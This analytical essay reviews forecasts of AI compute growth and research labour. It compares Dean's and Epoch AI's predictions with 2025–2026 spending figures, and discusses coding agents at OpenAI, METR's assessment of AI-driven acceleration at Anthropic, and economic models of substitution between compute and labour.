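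But that pace had already ended. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, training compute grew about 4.2x a year, so extending Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of 4x would have given a much better forecast than expecting a further slowdown. The three limits were real, but companies spent far more to get around them than most people expected. In late 2022, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated this spending.

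CSET's policy advice shows why the starting rate matters. CSET recommended that governments focus on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. That may have been good advice for other reasons, but a government that took it to mean compute would soon matter less would have been unprepared for 2023, when the computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold.

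### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean forecast that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The forecast combined better chips, at 1.35x a year, with more chip area produced, at 1.65x. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production until 2027, and chip factories to then slow growth in production to about 1.25x.

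Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates makers had sold by then. The forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean assumed a total of 8.5 million at the end of 2024, but Epoch's figures imply about 6.7 million. Dean also expected the total to grow 2.1x in 2025, but it tripled.

Dean's forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. Dean expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, but Epoch estimates that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 in total at the end of that year. For OpenAI, multiplying Dean's starting figure of 460,000 by Dean's annual growth rate for the leading company, 3.4x, gives about 1.6 million, close to Epoch's estimate of 1.7 million.

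The gap in the total will probably widen by the end of 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total will reach about 53 million, a third more than Dean's 40 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* supports this growth rate, reporting that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year.

A simple extrapolation would have done better. Dean estimated that makers produced 2 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and 5 million in 2024. Extending that 2.5x growth gives 12.5 million for 2025 and 31 million for 2026, and a total of 52 million. The better result was partly luck, because a growth rate from two yearly figures is very uncertain. Extending the sixfold growth in sales in 2023 would have given a forecast that was far too high.

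The forecast based on analysing the causes was still within about a third of the likely outcome, and underestimating spending explains much of the error. Dean expected spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### The lead-time forecast

Epoch AI's lead-time argument started from OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew 2.2x, from a yearly rate of about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. If companies wait to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next, longer construction times will slow that growth. Epoch's date of 2035 for a trillion dollars' worth of compute implies average growth of about 1.5x a year.

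Compute spending sped up instead of slowing down. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that it is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026. Extending the 2.2x annual trend from mid-2025 would have given $29 billion, and an immediate fall to 1.5x would have given $20 billion. Both forecasts were much too low, but the one without a slowdown was closer.

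Anthropic's accounts show the same acceleration. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), its compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half.

The reason is that companies have not waited for the returns from each step before committing to the next, as Epoch had assumed they would. Epoch had named this assumption as a weak point. By Tom's Hardware's calculation, Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of further capacity. Its five largest deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue.

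Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. So lead times are about as long as Epoch AI thought, but companies have ordered early enough to keep growing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. But if revenue disappoints, Anthropic will still owe payments for capacity it ordered when it was more optimistic, and the slowdown could be sharper than if investors had committed money gradually.

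Investment by the large cloud companies has not slowed either. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) found that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's count for four of these companies showed growth of 84%. The two figures probably differ because the counts treat leased equipment differently. Both are above the earlier trend of about 70% a year.

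That trend was a good guide for the year as a whole. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that first-quarter investment matched its earlier projection and was on track to reach about $770 billion for 2026, far more than analysts had expected in January.

### Why company spending is an imperfect test

Some of the growth in Anthropic's computing capacity and spending came from renting existing chips, which did not add to the world's total. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

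Higher prices also raise spending. If the 30% increase in chip rents applied to everything OpenAI used, its threefold rise in spending would buy only 2.3 times as much computing. The effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI gets much of its capacity through long contracts at prices agreed earlier.

Different measures can give different growth rates even for the same company over nearly the same period. OpenAI's spending grew 2.2x in the year to mid-2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled over 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Cheaper hardware explains part of the difference, since a 1.4x improvement in computing power per dollar would turn 2.2x growth in spending into 3.1x growth in computing power. The periods also differ by half a year. Whether a forecast of 3x growth counts as a success could therefore depend on which figure is used.

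The world total has the same ambiguity. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Dean's 18 million is too low if we count chips sold and too high if we count chips running. Dean also left out chips below a minimum performance, so the two counts may not cover the same chips.

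### What four forecasts can show

In three of the four cases, extending a recent, moderate growth rate worked better than forecasting a slowdown or modelling limits on production. This is weak evidence for extrapolation in general. If the two approaches were equally good, one of them would still do better in at least three of four independent cases about 63% of the time. These cases were also not independent, because the boom after ChatGPT decided three of them. A fall in AI investment in 2027 would make the 2025 forecasts look much better.

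Several of the predicted dates are also still in the future. Dean's total of 100 million H100-equivalents is for the end of 2027, and the predicted slowdown from chip factories comes after that. Epoch AI's lead-time forecast runs to 2035, and OpenAI's spending plans imply slower growth after 2026, so the forecasts could still be right about the direction of the change.

In May 2026, Epoch AI made another forecast of a break, with a firmer basis than a guess about investors' patience. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their computing capacity was growing faster than the total. If their capacity grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x, a 20% share reaches 100% by mid-2031. If the total grows 2.6x a year, it reaches 100% in late 2029. The two companies' growth therefore has to slow to the world's rate before then, unless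 the world's rate rises to match theirs.

Epoch thinks a rise would need enormous investment. Keeping up 4x growth at that point would mean more than doubling yearly spending from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The forecast gives a latest date for the change, but the slowdown could come years earlier. The lead-time forecast was wrong about an early slowdown in its first year.

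## Do headcounts still measure research labour?

Epoch AI's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic must eventually slow down was about computing capacity, which outsiders can estimate from chip sales. Research labour is harder to track because AI systems now do some of the work and are not included in headcounts. If they do enough of it, a forecaster could predict the number of researchers correctly and still be badly wrong about how much research gets done.

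### Agents in OpenAI's research organisation

The most detailed public figures, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), cover coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run experiments and fix technical problems on a researcher's instructions. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, so their running time relative to human labour had at least tripled in about two and a half months.

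At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Epoch AI fitted trends with a breakpoint to this spending and reported in October that the spending had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* shows similar growth over a longer period. Median use in research, measured by the amount of text the AI systems produced, rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling every 1.2 months.

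Part of the monthly doubling may be a one-off jump. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that median spending was flat in June and July and then rose steeply in August, and guessed that a new model had caused the rise. A one-off jump can distort a breakpoint fit, because the fit's latest growth rate comes from a short final segment.

The trend cannot last long in any case. OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 comes to $137 million a day. If 2,000 people in research each used an average of $2,000 a day, an invented figure between the median and the 90th percentile, they would use about 3% of that budget. Five more doublings would use up roughly the whole budget. Running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, but even if it costs a quarter as much, they would reach the limit only two months later.

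### Why running time is not output

OpenAI's research labour in August would have been 4.1 times what its staff could do alone if an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, and 1.3 times if it were worth a tenth as much. The agents' running time doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because an hour spent on a failed attempt counts the same as an hour that produces a useful result.

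People also spend time directing the agents. OpenAI found that the agents succeeded more often at researchers' tasks as the year went on. But over the last six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than 60 AI research tasks. High-level planning remained a minimal part of that output, so the agents mostly do the parts of research that are easiest to hand over.

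AI systems do some work that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes customers taking on jobs that used to need too much specialist time. Such jobs are worth something, but less than a researcher would have been paid to do them, so counting them at the full human rate overstates the gain in research labour.

METR, the organisation that evaluated Anthropic's progress, has tried to measure the value of agents' work in money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared agents with volunteers who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% cut in training time. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress.

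METR then calculated the budget above which a human gets more improvement per dollar than the agent. It ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models. This is only one task, the models started from an already highly optimised program, and newer models may do better.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a related objection using OpenAI's own data. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark trends had implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and many real research tasks can't be graded that way.

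Only so many workers can usefully share a project, too. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, criticises the standard models for assuming that doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Because someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, three agents working at once achieve less than one researcher who works three times as fast.

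Even so, the gain is probably large. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models. If the new code is as good as the old, all the models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

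### Adding people and agents together

Forecasters have combined the two kinds of labour in different ways, and the choice determines how much a headcount matters. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI system that can fully replace a researcher. They add the two together:

research labour = people + (A × K) / c

K is the compute that runs the agents, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute needed for one agent. With 2,000 people and enough compute for 6,000 agents, research labour is 2,000 + 6,000 = 8,000. Doubling the staff raises it by 25%, and doubling the agents' compute raises it by 75%.

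Present agents can't do everything a researcher does, so a model of the near future needs tasks that only people can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Kwa, assumes that people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, and that those tasks set the pace:

research labour = people / (1 − f)

If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into the rest, so research labour is twice the headcount. The multiple is 10 when AI does 90% of the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. Kwa put the automated share at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which implies a multiple of 1.33 to 2.

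A slowdown in headcount growth might therefore be hardly visible in research labour. Kwa assumes that staff numbers double every year until 2029 and then grow only 10% a year. But if f, the automated share of AI research and development, rises from 90% to 95% in a year when staff grow by 10%, research labour still grows 2.2x.

The model links f to compute, which Kwa multiplies by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. This product has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI to go from doing half of the tasks to doing 73% of them. A company can therefore add research labour by buying chips, without hiring anyone.

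More chips and better software help in different ways, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Better AI lets the same compute do more research work, and it shrinks the set of tasks that only humans can do. In the paper, the tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. More work on tasks that agents already do therefore adds less and less unless they also learn new ones.

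That model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes it as an input separate from the compute that runs AI agents, so a company can have plenty of AI labour but too few chips to test its ideas.

### When compute slows and labour does not

The labour version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues shows what this means for a forecast. They assume that algorithms improve according to

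rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

E is compute for experiments, L is research labour, α is labour's weight, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, A can grow steadily only if the growing research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so

growth of A = r × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

where r = λ/β. The length of task that AI can complete then depends on the algorithms and on training compute.

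If the growth rates of compute and labour both halve, so does the growth rate of task length. Whitfill and colleagues think this scenario plausible because the same investors pay for both. If compute growth halves but OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6x a year, they estimate that growth in task length falls by about 45%. So human hiring makes little difference to the forecast, even though their estimate of α for OpenAI is 0.67.

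With compute growing 4x a year, as OpenAI's fleet recently has, the same parameters imply that research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to fully offset a halving of compute growth. Hiring cannot produce growth that fast, but AI agents might. The required growth depends heavily on α, labour's share. Kwa's note puts α between 0.12 and 0.35, and at 0.25 research labour would have to grow about 240x a year.

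The four-year delay in reaching one-month tasks, from 2029 to 2033, comes from the version with α at zero and a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

Some experimental evidence suggests that task length increases with training compute. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. In both families, task length rose with compute at a similar rate over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest compute. When they included this levelling off in their forecast, the predicted delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

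But with α at zero, progress can speed up only if compute growth does, which rules out any gain from AI research labour.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best available check on that assumption. For 11 weeks, METR's staff studied internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index score has grown 1.9x as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

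METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup in progress. Hiring cannot explain it either, because Anthropic's staff have grown a little more slowly since 2024 than before. A forecaster who measured research labour by headcount would have expected a slight slowdown in the year that the pace of progress roughly doubled.

The finding changes the 2033 forecast substantially if it holds outside Anthropic. At twice the old pace from October 2025, AI systems would reach one-month tasks by about mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's old spending plans begins. This calculation is rough because METR measured benchmark scores at a different company rather than task length.

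The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, adds that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. However, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

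The evidence that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is the weakest part. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. In a post on X quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

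Employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, where those with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that employees working 4 times as fast at everything would make AI progress 1.75x faster. If the same relation held at higher speeds, the 12x that employees reported would make progress 2.7x faster. AI's share of METR's estimate is a speed-up of about 1.7x, which corresponds to employees being roughly 4 times as productive, a third of what they reported.

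Few people forecast this speed-up in AI R&D. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

In the labour version of the model, with compute growing 4x a year and α at 0.67, research labour would have to grow about 18x a year, instead of 1.6x, to make progress 1.7x as fast. The running time of OpenAI's agents grew much faster than that in the summer of 2026. So either most of the extra hours contributed little or, since the formula describes the long run, their effect had not yet arrived. Both are probably true.

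### Can more labour make up for less compute?

Whether AI labour can keep speeding up progress depends on how easily it can replace experiments. Some argue that it can replace many of them, because better researchers waste less compute by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models and extrapolating the results to large ones. Others argue that someone eventually has to test each idea at close to full scale, and that these tests need more compute as the largest models grow.

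Economists express this disagreement as one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and extra labour adds nothing. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays the same, based on Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights on both inputs.

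| σ | Labour grows 10-fold | Labour grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x |

At 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many agents a company runs. The four rows differ by less than a factor of five for a 10-fold increase in labour, but by a factor of 35 for a 100-fold increase.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased their compute per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are therefore easy to substitute for each other.

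They then measured research compute in near-frontier experiments, dividing it by the compute of the company's training runs. Each experiment took more compute over time because the training runs grew so fast. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but indistinguishable from zero. For the same companies and years, compute and labour therefore look like almost perfect substitutes or almost perfect complements, depending on the unit used for compute.

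Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The data for raw compute are better, but if that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and it changed the answer completely.

That test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies' research compute was not measured independently. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of training runs therefore appears on both sides of their equation. They warn that the estimate for frontier experiments "could be badly wrong", since it amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. In later work with Snodin and Becker, Whitfill assumed that experiments took nine times as much compute as training runs. An error in the ratio would affect the estimates of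 σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

Twenty-seven observations are too few to settle the question. METR's findings suggest that labour still helps, at least for now. If σ were close to zero, cheap AI labour could not have sped up Anthropic's progress without a matching increase in experiments. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

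Compute for experiments may also have grown, which weakens the inference. At OpenAI, each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's available compute had also grown substantially. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. A low σ would look the same in the data as a high one until a company ran out of spare compute for its agents' ideas.

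### Forecasting compute and labour together

If chips can do research, the supply of research labour depends on the supply of chips, so a break in the trend for chips would also break the trend for research labour. The calculation below uses Kwa's model to estimate how large this effect might be. It applies to a time when AI does most research tasks, and uses the middle of Kwa's range for how fast automation spreads.

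When compute grows 2.6x a year and software efficiency 5x, labour per person grows about 2.5x a year. If staff numbers also double, total research labour grows about 5x. In a scenario where investors stop increasing their spending, compute grows only 1.4x a year, through better hardware, and staff numbers grow 10%. Labour per person then grows 2.0x a year if software keeps improving at the old rate, but only 1.4x if software slows in proportion to compute. Total research labour grows between 1.5x and 2.2x a year. A forecaster who modelled staff and compute separately, and expected a break only in compute, would still predict 5x.

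Forecasting compute and research labour separately also understates the uncertainty. Suppose the typical error in a two-year forecast is a factor of 2.1 for each, and progress depends equally on both. Independent errors would partly cancel, giving a combined error of a factor of 1.7, but if both errors came from the same mistake about investment, the combined error would still be a factor of 2.1.

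Better agents in turn make compute more valuable, which gives AI companies a reason to buy more of it. A new model can change their demand within weeks. A forecast that treats chip sales as fixed would miss this effect.

Total compute is probably easier to forecast than its separate uses, because companies can quickly move it between them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute it used for reinforcement learning on them fell 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Forecasting the total first, then dividing it among training, experiments, agents and customers, keeps the parts from adding up to more than the total. If agent spending kept doubling every month, the parts would exceed the total within about half a year.

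Headcounts remain the right measure for planning doctoral places, visas or offices, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results. But to forecast research labour, a forecaster also needs a series for the share of tasks that still require a person. OpenAI's records of how often people had to intervene are a start, but they cover only a few months. OpenAI also notes that measures of how well agents do researchers' tasks are complex to develop and validate. For now, a forecaster has to estimate f from expert judgement and give it a wide range.
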